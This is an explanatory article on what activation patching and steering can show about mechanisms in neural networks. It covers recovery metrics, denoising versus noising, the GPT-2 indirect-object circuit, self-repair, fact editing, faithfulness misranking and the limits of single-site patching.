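# What counts as causal evidence for a mechanism in activation patching and steering

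## Patching, steering and the claims they are used to support

Activation patching and steering are techniques for studying how neural networks compute their answers. In both, a researcher changes some of the numbers inside the network while it runs and observes the effect on the output. Patching replaces them with numbers from a run of the same network on a different input, while steering usually adds a vector the researcher has chosen. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, rely heavily on both techniques to explain how a model recalls a fact, picks a name or adds two numbers. They disagree about how far the experiments support such explanations.

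Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long vector, which a stack of layers then updates. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The residual stream is the running vector at a given position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains attention heads, which let a position draw on earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

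A site is any place where a researcher reads or changes an activation. It can be as large as a whole layer or as small as the output of one attention head at one position. It can also be a subspace, a set of directions in activation space along which the researcher changes the activation while keeping the rest of it fixed.

### One patch in three passes

Lincroft and colleagues explain patching with two prompts that differ as little as possible. The model completes the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris", and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome".

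In the first pass, the researcher runs the source prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and saves the activations. This is the clean run. In the second pass, the researcher runs the target prompt unchanged and records the answer. This is called the corrupt run, although there need not be anything wrong with the prompt. In the third pass, the researcher runs the target prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. In a demonstration on a longer version of these prompts, patching in the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower" changed the model's answer about the Colosseum from Rome to Paris.

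That one vector therefore held enough of the difference between the two prompts to flip the answer. Testing whether the vector is also necessary requires a patch in the other direction. Researchers typically repeat the procedure over many layers, positions and prompt pairs, and plot where the effect is large.

To compare sites they need a number. The usual one is a recovery score, the share of the gap between the corrupt and clean runs that the patch closes:

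recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Each term is the value of some metric in that run. A common metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupt run and +2 after the patch. Recovery is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the metric, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Scores below 0 or above 1 are possible because some components reduce the logit difference.

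### What the score depends on

The same patch can earn quite different scores. Take the numbers above, assume that Paris and Rome are the only answers in play, and compute the score from probabilities instead:

| Logit difference after the patch | Recovery in logit difference | Recovery in probability of "Paris" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Rome |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
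| +2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Paris |

Probability exaggerates changes near the point where the model switches answers and compresses changes elsewhere. Counting right answers distorts the results more, because a patch that restores a quarter of the effect scores zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore put most trust in the logit difference. Components add their contributions to the residual stream, and the logit difference tracks those additions almost linearly. It also cancels out anything that raises both answers' logits equally. However, as the middle row shows, a patch that only damages the model, so that it no longer prefers either city, scores 0.5 without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits as well.

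*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows how much the choice of metric matters in real models. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, it compares the effect of patching at the last token of the subject ("Tower") with the effect at the tokens in its middle. The last token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle ones when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. With another way of producing the corrupt run, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the metric alone determined which tokens had the larger effect.

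Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add large Gaussian noise to the vectors of its key tokens, instead of swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers on 145 pairs of factual prompts and found that, with noise, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with swapped tokens, which hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in the model GPT-J, swapping tokens gave the clearer result. The two methods can therefore lead to different conclusions about where in a model a computation happens.

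Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in ordinary use. Their evidence comes from indirect object identification, a much-studied task. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". GPT-2 small does this partly through attention heads known as Name Movers, which attend to a name and copy it. On normal prompts, these heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Swapping the names kept that pattern with the roles reversed, whereas adding noise split the attention, with 0.26 going to one name and 0.21 to the other. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that direct the Name Movers, recovery was 1.04 after a swap and only 0.49 after noise.

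Even with a well-behaved corrupt prompt, patching finds only the parts of the model that respond to what the prompt changes. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses the parts that make the model answer with a country, since they do the same thing in both runs.

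Patching methods and recovery scores still vary between papers, so a recovery of 0.8 in one may not be comparable to 0.8 in another. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) uses Gaussian noise and counts how often a patch restores the original prediction. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) computes the share of the gap closed on an internal vector near the end of the network, and does not include the output in the score.

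### Steering, probes and points on a circle

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes the classical recipe for steering as replacing an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets how hard to push. More elaborate versions move the activation along a curve. Either way, the researcher needs to know which direction to push in, and often gets it from a probe, a small model trained to predict some variable from activations. The probe reads activations without changing how the network runs.

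Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, combined the two in Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained probes on plain sums such as "8+5=". Each pair of probes reads the sum as a position on a circle with a certain period. With period 10, for instance, the sums 3 and 13 share a point, and 6 and 7 lie 36 degrees apart. They then tested calendar questions such as "What is four months after March?", for which the model should reach 7, for July. At layer 18 of the last token, they changed the part of the activation that the probes read so that it represented 6, and expected the model to answer June. Across months, weekdays and hours of the day, the outputs shifted towards the targets. However, the researchers had to set the new values at ten times their natural size, and they infer that these directions alone may not fully override what the later layers compute.

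Positions on a circle are a geometric readout, a measurement of how activations lie relative to one another. The best-known case is the days of the week. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged a model's activations over many sentences for each day, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The seven averages fall in calendar order around a circle, with neighbours 44 to 60 degrees apart. The ring that researchers draw through these seven measured points is an interpolation, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model treats the days more like seven separate states than like stretches of a continuous loop.

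### Four claims

Papers often slide between four claims that need different evidence. The question "What month is six months after August?" can illustrate all of them.

1. *This site affects the output.* Overwriting the activation at layer 18, last token, changes the month the model names.
2. *This site carries variable V.* The activation above the word "August" contains the information that the month is August.
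3. *The model uses V in this form.* Later computation depends on the month as a position on a twelve-month circle.
4. *The model computes the answer by this algorithm.* It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

Patching a whole activation supports the claim that the activation affects the output, but doesn't identify which of the many things in it is responsible. A successful probe supports the claim that the information is present, but the network may not use it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that if a probe can predict from a layer whether the model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable there, but this doesn't establish whether that layer computes it. They also argue that a steering vector that reliably produces refusals is useful for controlling the model, but may mix several concepts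 or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. To show that the model uses a variable in a particular form, an experiment has to change that form and leave other things alone, which is why some researchers train an algorithm to find the subspaces they patch.

Research on calendar arithmetic shows that finding a representation in a model does not establish that the model uses it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported circular representations of days and months and argued, partly from interventions, that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B calculate with them. Feucht and colleagues also found a circle at the input word's position in every layer they examined. At the last token, where layer 18 combines the month with the number to add, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. When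 they patched part of the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Since 14 and 2 are the same point on a twelve-month circle, a state that distinguishes them must contain something other than a position on that circle.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports, often because of verbs like "encodes". They attribute this to the field's young vocabulary and do not claim that the findings are unreliable.

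The word "mechanism" is best kept for the claim about the algorithm. A mechanism consists of the parts of the network that together produce the behaviour, what they do and how they are organised. This definition comes from the philosophy of science. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces it to Machamer and colleagues (2000), and *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes a near-identical version from the philosopher Stuart Glennan. Within interpretability, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, similarly ask what the algorithm is and where in the network it sits. Usage elsewhere is looser. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four senses of "mechanistic" in the field, and only the narrowest requires a causal claim.

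### Is the output enough?

That a well-run patch shows an effect on the output is common ground. The quarrel is over the climb from there to a mechanism.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, observes that "causal method" in this field generally means intervening on inputs or activations and recording the change in output or behaviour. This approach suits neural networks unusually well because experimenters can inspect and set any part of the computation from input to output. It also guards against relying on patterns that a probe can find but the model does not use. On this view, a doubtful result should be checked with more interventions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for a pattern of behavioural results in which patching restores the behaviour, deleting the component destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over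 to new examples. A pragmatic group, which Joshi and colleagues associate with Nanda and others, goes further and judges interpretability by success on well-chosen test tasks, whether or not the model's internals have been explained.

The opposing argument is that too many explanations of a network's internals fit the same outputs. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found many subnetworks that reproduced the behaviour without error, and two different algorithms that got a perfect score on the field's standard intervention test. Joshi and colleagues argue in their reply to the pragmatists that success on a test task therefore carries over to new conditions only if it has ruled out explanations that would pass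 the test but fail under those conditions.

Mueller regards interventions as better evidence than correlations, but argues that a test tied to the output can miss real causes. If two components each suffice for an answer, removing either one alone changes nothing. The test can also miss steps far upstream. An earlier analysis of how the small model Pythia 70M continues a numbered list found an internal feature for "the next item" but did not explain where it came from. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the target, and found that earlier features for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences feed into it.

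Some experimenters now measure both the model's answer and its internal activations. Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, patched the activations of YES and NO markers in a grid puzzle, then checked whether this restored the right answer and the arrangement of activations at a later layer. It restored both in the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models, but moving only the average position of the markers restored almost nothing.

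Testing a network's internal states does not guarantee a single explanation either. In the XOR networks, rival explanations of the same subnetwork passed criteria that included one requiring the neurons' activations to line up consistently with the steps of the proposed logic circuit. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, instead attribute the limit to the set of internal states that an experiment reaches. Patching one site at a time can miss an interaction between two sites, so they propose changing both together while still measuring the output. But a hypothesis in their framework is only a rule that predicts the output from the state of the chosen sites. Two algorithms that give the same predictions count as one, so a researcher could answer every question in the framework and still not know which of them the model runs.

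## Restoring the output by patching whole components

The activation from "Tower" passed a test of sufficiency when it made the model place the Colosseum in Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda call patching a clean activation into a corrupt run denoising. In noising, the researcher patches a corrupt activation into the clean run. If the right answer disappears, the clean activation was necessary for it.

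The two directions of patching are asymmetric because the effect of a patch depends on the state of all the parts the researcher left unpatched.

### Either input, or both

Suppose that component C produces the answer and reads from two others, A and B. Give each the value 1 when its activation is clean and 0 when it is corrupt. In an OR circuit, C works if either input is clean. In an AND circuit, it needs both. Patching A alone then has these effects:

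| Circuit | Clean A into the corrupt run | Corrupt A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1: the answer returns | 0 OR 1 = 1: nothing changes |
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0: nothing changes | 0 AND 1 = 0: the answer breaks |

The same holds for B, while patching C has an effect in all four cases. Denoising therefore finds every part of the OR circuit but only C in the AND circuit, and noising does the reverse. A researcher who ran only necessity tests on the OR circuit would conclude that neither input matters. Heimersheim and Nanda expect both patterns in real transformers, with heads that use one another's outputs behaving like an AND and redundant heads in parallel behaving like an OR.

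Running both tests can identify the inputs to an AND gate or an OR gate, but not to every combination of the two. Suppose component C works if it receives A and B together, or D and E together. Patching one clean input into a corrupt run doesn't complete either pair, and patching one corrupt input into a clean run leaves the other pair intact. Both tests therefore miss all four inputs when they are patched one at a time.

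A successful denoising patch also reveals little about the steps before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a tiny model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects everything before it. Denoising only the head or only the word "Peace" restores nothing, whereas noising identifies all three. Sufficiency tests thus tend to identify a point that all the needed information passes through, and can miss the computation that produced that information.

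Mueller connects the problem of redundant parts to an old puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either throw is removed, so neither throw counts as a cause under a test that removes one at a time. In another version, Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, but a researcher has to remove her throw to discover this.

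Researchers have found the second pattern in language models, but Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated the first in a large one, where the effects of several components usually add up, so each has some detectable effect. Ignoring a few redundant components makes the search more manageable, but Mueller argues that it could bias the whole picture, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Mueller proposes injecting activations where they are absent as well as removing them where they are present, and searching over sets of components, at least greedily, since testing every set is infeasible.

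### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example of this kind of work is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which describes how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in sentences where John is named twice and gives something to Mary. The paper explains this behaviour with a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry it out. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Over more than 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

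The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that carry out these steps, starting at the output and working backwards. They mainly used path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as straight to the logits or into one later head, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything downstream. This separates a head's direct influence from influence that passes through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious answer.

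Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called Name Movers, directly raise the correct name's score. To check whether they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Four heads in layers 7 and 8, which Wang and colleagues call S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject of the sentence), steer the Name Movers away from "John". They read from the second "John", where earlier heads have detected that the name is a repeat. These earlier heads mostly supply the position of the first "John". When the researchers patched in the earlier heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the amount it fell when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads themselves.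 Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of that fall. This is stronger evidence than a large effect at a site, because it separates information about position from information about the name.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the heads lower the right name's score, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model relies on spotting repeats, repeating the right name as well should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small scored the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

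"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the circuit as a whole by replacing the activation of every head outside it with an average over the three-name sentences. This test measures circuit faithfulness, which is how well the remaining parts reproduce the whole model's output. The logit difference came within 0.46 of the original 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. But the test left the MLPs in place, and removing all of them after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The 87% therefore describes the heads working together with MLPs that nobody had explained.

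A smaller circuit, without the two opposing heads or a group of backup heads, came within 0.1, so it scored better on this measure despite being less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this can happen when leaving out components that lower the score makes up for having missed others that raise it.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then checked whether the two still performed alike. Performance was similar when they removed a random set of heads or one whole class. But a greedy search found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

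The task is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study when GPT-2 small fails, partly because the published circuit provides a comparison. The circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 could list its main classes of heads in an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), although it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, so an AI agent that reports finding this circuit may only be remembering it.

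### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all the Name Movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, most of which had contributed little before, copied the right name to the output. In a necessity test, the Name Movers would have seemed nearly irrelevant, although they do most of the copying in the intact model.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this was a product of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how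 far that logit falls when the researcher replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt and lets all later layers recompute.

For most layers, the total effect of removal was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. After one attention layer was removed, another a little further on often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally suppress the top answer, also suppressed it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss.

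Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the right answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, the model did better without the head.

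Some of this compensation comes from normalization rather than from another component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the division amplifies whatever remains, including support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. The amplification is a side effect of an intervention that can put the network into a state no input would produce.

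Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel the head's output. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7*x* in response. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. It is unclear whether the head's "true" effect is *x* or 0.3*x*. McGrath and colleagues raise the related question of whether responsibility lies with the layer that performs the computation in the intact model or with the parts that would replace it.

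Even the label "backup" may partly reflect the choice of prompts. Rushing and Nanda found that on more general text, the backup heads sometimes copy names while the Name Movers are intact. They suggest that each layer may refine the model's current prediction, so that several heads can do the same job and the earliest usually does it. But they also note that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have replacements, and that the S-Inhibition Heads belong to a chain of steps that is hard to describe as repeated refinement of a prediction. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continues research on the topic.

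Researchers can often find circuits despite self-repair. If 30% of a large effect survives, the component still stands out, and the researcher only has to decide whether it belongs in the circuit. Self-repair is more likely to mislead when the component's effect is small to begin with, or on narrow sets of prompts where the repair can be complete, as it nearly was for the Name Movers. A small effect from removing a component is therefore poor evidence that the intact model does not use it.

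### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, it should also show where to change that fact. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used this reasoning to design ROME, which alters the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. They chose the layer by causal tracing, a form of denoising in which the noise is added to the subject of the sentence. The average effect over many facts was largest in fairly early layers, and edits there worked well.

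Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether patching results predict editing success for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. For each fact, at each of several layers, they measured how much patching restored the right answer and how well ROME could install a false one, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the patching result raised this to 94.8%.

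Those last figures make tracing look worse than it should, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Layer choice then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when they made editing resemble tracing, by training the model to give the right answer even with noise on the subject.

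Their explanation is that tracing finds where the model carries information about the fact while it answers, whereas editing requires a place where a change can override that information. Because the residual stream accumulates contributions from many layers, one altered layer may outweigh several others. The tracing evidence therefore still holds, at least for short factual prompts in models of this size. But the result undermines the common practice of confirming a location by showing that an intervention there changes the behaviour, since an intervention elsewhere might have worked just as well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) addresses this problem directly.

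A component can look important in activation patching because it gathers signals produced earlier. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to address this by patching weights instead of activations. They start with a base model and a copy trained further to follow instructions. Keeping the prompt fixed, they move the weights of one head or neuron from the trained copy into the base model and measure how far an internal activation shifts towards a direction associated with following the instruction. This tests whether training changed that component itself in a way that helps the model follow instructions.

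In their account, early components are the likely sources of the ability, heads in the middle layers collect and route the signal, and later parts turn it into text. Sun and colleagues also used the scores to decide how to merge several specialised models, and got the best average performance across the combinations they tested. This suggests that locating an ability in the weights can guide changes to them. It does not overturn the result of Hase and colleagues, because merging models is a different task from rewriting a fact.

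### Does a higher faithfulness score pick the better circuit?

Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand. Researchers now often use algorithms that propose many circuits and keep those with high faithfulness scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether researchers can trust the score when choosing between two circuits they already have.

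They compared circuits of equal size so that none would score better just by keeping more of the model. In most tasks a circuit was a set of connections. To score it, they ran the model while replacing the signal on every connection outside the circuit with its value on another prompt (resampling), its average over many prompts, or zero. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting output probabilities and those of the intact model. KL divergence is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. They defined faithfulness as the negative of the average divergence.

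Faithfulness scores were checked against behaviour on 100 held-out prompts, measured by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, even when that answer was wrong. For one task, predicting a year later than a given one, the measure was the number of valid answers instead. The behavioural measurement always used resampling. A pair of circuits was misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the behavioural measure.

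Four of the 14 tasks used circuits that people had found in ordinary pretrained models, including the indirect-object circuit. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built with known mechanisms. Geng and colleagues first made rival circuits by swapping some of the connections in these reference circuits for others, without using a discovery algorithm. Under resampling, they found misranked pairs of rivals in every task, at rates from 0.7% to 16.3%.

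They then ran four discovery algorithms 30 times on each task. ACDC removes connections one after another and checks the effect by patching. EAP estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging gradients along a path. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. Comparing only circuits that came from the same algorithm and task, they obtained these results under resampling:

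| Algorithm | Pretrained models: pairs misranked | Average loss in agreement | InterpBench: pairs misranked | Average loss in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 7.2% | 0.32 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 2.5% | 0.11 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 8.4% | 0.34 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 16.2% | 0.12 points |

The loss is how much lower the higher-scoring circuit did on the yardstick, in percentage points, averaged over the misranked pairs.

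Geng and colleagues blame context distortion, their term for what happens when the parts inside a circuit go on computing but receive inputs unlike those in the intact model. A circuit may then score well because the replacements happen to disrupt it little. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs where the loss was at least half a point and the error persisted on the held-out prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

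They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections, typically a single group, was enough.

This is good evidence that the score depends on signals from outside the circuit, sometimes on very few of them. Whether the score was *wrong* is harder to establish. Matching the model's probabilities and matching its answers are different goals, as a small example shows. Assume that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers:

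| | Intact model | Circuit X | Circuit Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary", prompt 1 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Probability of "Mary", prompt 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Answers that match the model | – | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Average KL divergence | – | 0.001 | 0.17 |

Circuit X has a much better faithfulness score but does worse on answers, because a tiny change flipped the order of two nearly tied answers. Few people would call it the worse account of the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ in this way, but argue that this matters only if the differences are large in practice. They also found similar rates of misranking when they scored circuits by difference in logits or probability. However, those scores are also graded, so a near-tie can cause the same disagreement.

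Most of the losses under resampling are small. In a task with one answer per prompt, running each of the 100 held-out prompts with three sets of replacement signals gives 300 answers, so a loss of one percentage point is three answers. The headline rates include every gap, and with so few prompts some of the gaps will be due to chance. Among the hand-edited circuits in pretrained models, only 333 of 50,535 pairs (about 0.7%) were misranked with a loss of five points or more. Replacing outside signals with zeros instead of resampling them raised this to 10,607 pairs (21%).

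InterpBench shows the same contrast when the known mechanism is compared with an edited rival. The score misranked 539 of 1,769 such pairs with zeros and 50 with resampling, and none of those 50 involved a loss of five points. The evidence against zeros is therefore much stronger than the evidence against resampling.

The choice of yardstick creates a further difficulty. If the score is measured by replacing signals with zeros and the yardstick by resampling them, some of the disagreement may reflect the different replacements. If both use resampling, the circuits work in the same kind of distorted context for both measurements, so distortion could explain a disagreement only if it affected probabilities more than answers. Restoring signals changed the score while the yardstick kept its original value, but if replacement signals can make one misleading, they can do the same to the other.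 It also matters how often the same search, with its 50 attempts, would overturn a correct ranking.

A circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism, so Geng and colleagues claim only that the score fails to track behaviour. They also cannot remove the distortion from their reference measure by restoring all the signals from outside the circuit, because any two circuits would then reproduce the intact model's output perfectly, leaving no difference to compare.

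## Proofs of what patching data can and cannot distinguish

Researchers assemble most circuits from effects measured one component at a time. Suppose patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5. Using that number to describe the rest of the circuit assumes that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head had behaved differently. Kadu and colleagues proved that single-site patching generally cannot test this assumption, and identified which interactions it can miss.

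The argument starts with the internal states that an experiment produces. If two hypotheses about the mechanism predict the same output at every one of these states, the experiment's outputs cannot favour either, however precise the measurements. The recorded activations alone therefore determine which hypotheses the experiment can tell apart.

### Two sites and two lines

Site B takes the output of site A as input, and a single number summarises the activation at each site, *a* for A and *b* for B. We assume the connection is affine, so *b* = *ma* + *c*. On the clean prompt, the values are *a*₀ and *b*₀ = *ma*₀ + *c*.

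When the researcher patches A, the model recomputes B, so the state stays on the line *b* = *ma* + *c*. When the researcher patches B, the model has already computed A, so the state moves along the line *a* = *a*₀. Patching one site at a time never leaves these two lines, whichever prompts supply the replacement values. Now consider this term:

g = (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*)

The first factor is zero whenever A has its clean value, and the second is zero whenever B has the value it would compute from A. So g is zero on both lines, and adding any multiple of it to a hypothesis changes none of the predictions for single-site patches. Kadu and colleagues call the set of all such undetectable differences the experiment's blind space.

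For example, let *b* = 2*a* + 1, with clean values *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. Under hypothesis H1 the output is *a* + *b*, and under H2 it is *a* + *b* + g.

| Intervention | *a* | *b* | Output under H1 | Output under H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch A to 2, let B recompute | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Patch B to 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Patch A to 2 and B to 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Patch A to 2, hold B at 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

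Single-site patching produces only the first three rows, where the hypotheses agree. To distinguish between the hypotheses, the researcher has to control both sites, either by replacing both values (joint patching) or by patching A while holding B at its clean value (clamping).

Using only clamping would not solve the problem. Experiments that change one site and clamp the other test only points on the lines *a* = *a*₀ and *b* = *b*₀, so they cannot detect the term (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀), which is zero on both lines. Unless the connection is flat, each design detects a difference that the other misses.

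### Counting what goes undetected

A cubic function of two variables has ten coefficients, one each for 1, *a*, *b*, *a*², *ab*, *b*², *a*³, *a*²*b*, *ab*² and *b*³. Along a straight line it becomes a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients, so data from one line can fix at most four numbers. Single-site data come from two lines but fix only seven numbers, because the lines cross at the clean state, where both describe the same output. The other three dimensions, 30% of the class, consist of all combinations of g, *a*g and *b*g.

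With more sites there are more lines, all passing through the clean state, and each adds three numbers to what the data fix. But the number of possible cubic functions grows faster:

| Sites | Dimensions of the cubic class | Fixed by single-site data | Undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 (30.0%) |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 (50.0%) |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 22 (62.9%) |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 40 (71.4%) |

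Patching every combination of four values per site would determine any member of the class, but it takes 16 combinations for two sites and 1,024 for five. With two sites, adding the clamped patches to the ordinary ones takes less compute. The clamped patches add a third line and leave only one of the ten dimensions undetectable.

The percentages describe a class of functions that the researcher chose, not the probability that patching has missed something in a real network. If the researcher allowed only quadratic functions of two sites, for instance, the undetectable share would be one dimension in six.

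These exact results hold for idealised connections, and they depend on the connection's shape. If B responds to A through a normalisation step, the simplest undetectable term has degree 5 instead of 2. If it responds through a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, no polynomial is undetectable. An undetectable polynomial has to be zero along the whole path that B follows, which is harder when the path is a complicated curve. Kadu and colleagues note that the proofs don't establish whether a full transformer contains any mechanism that single-site patching strictly cannot detect.

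### Weak evidence in real models

To see how far the idealised case carries over to real models, they recorded activations in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five tasks, including identifying indirect objects. In each of the 185 runs they analysed, they patched the outputs of two attention layers and measured how strongly the model's output favoured one candidate answer over the other.

In all 185 runs, single-site patching could detect every cubic difference at least slightly. B's recomputed values scatter around the fitted line, so g is small but not zero at the states that single-site patching reaches. To measure how much more visible g was under joint patching, the researchers computed the mean square of g over the states each design reached. It was more than ten times larger under joint patching in 171 runs. In 180 runs, the ratio of the joint to the single-site mean square was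 larger for g than for at least 95% of 200 randomly chosen differences.

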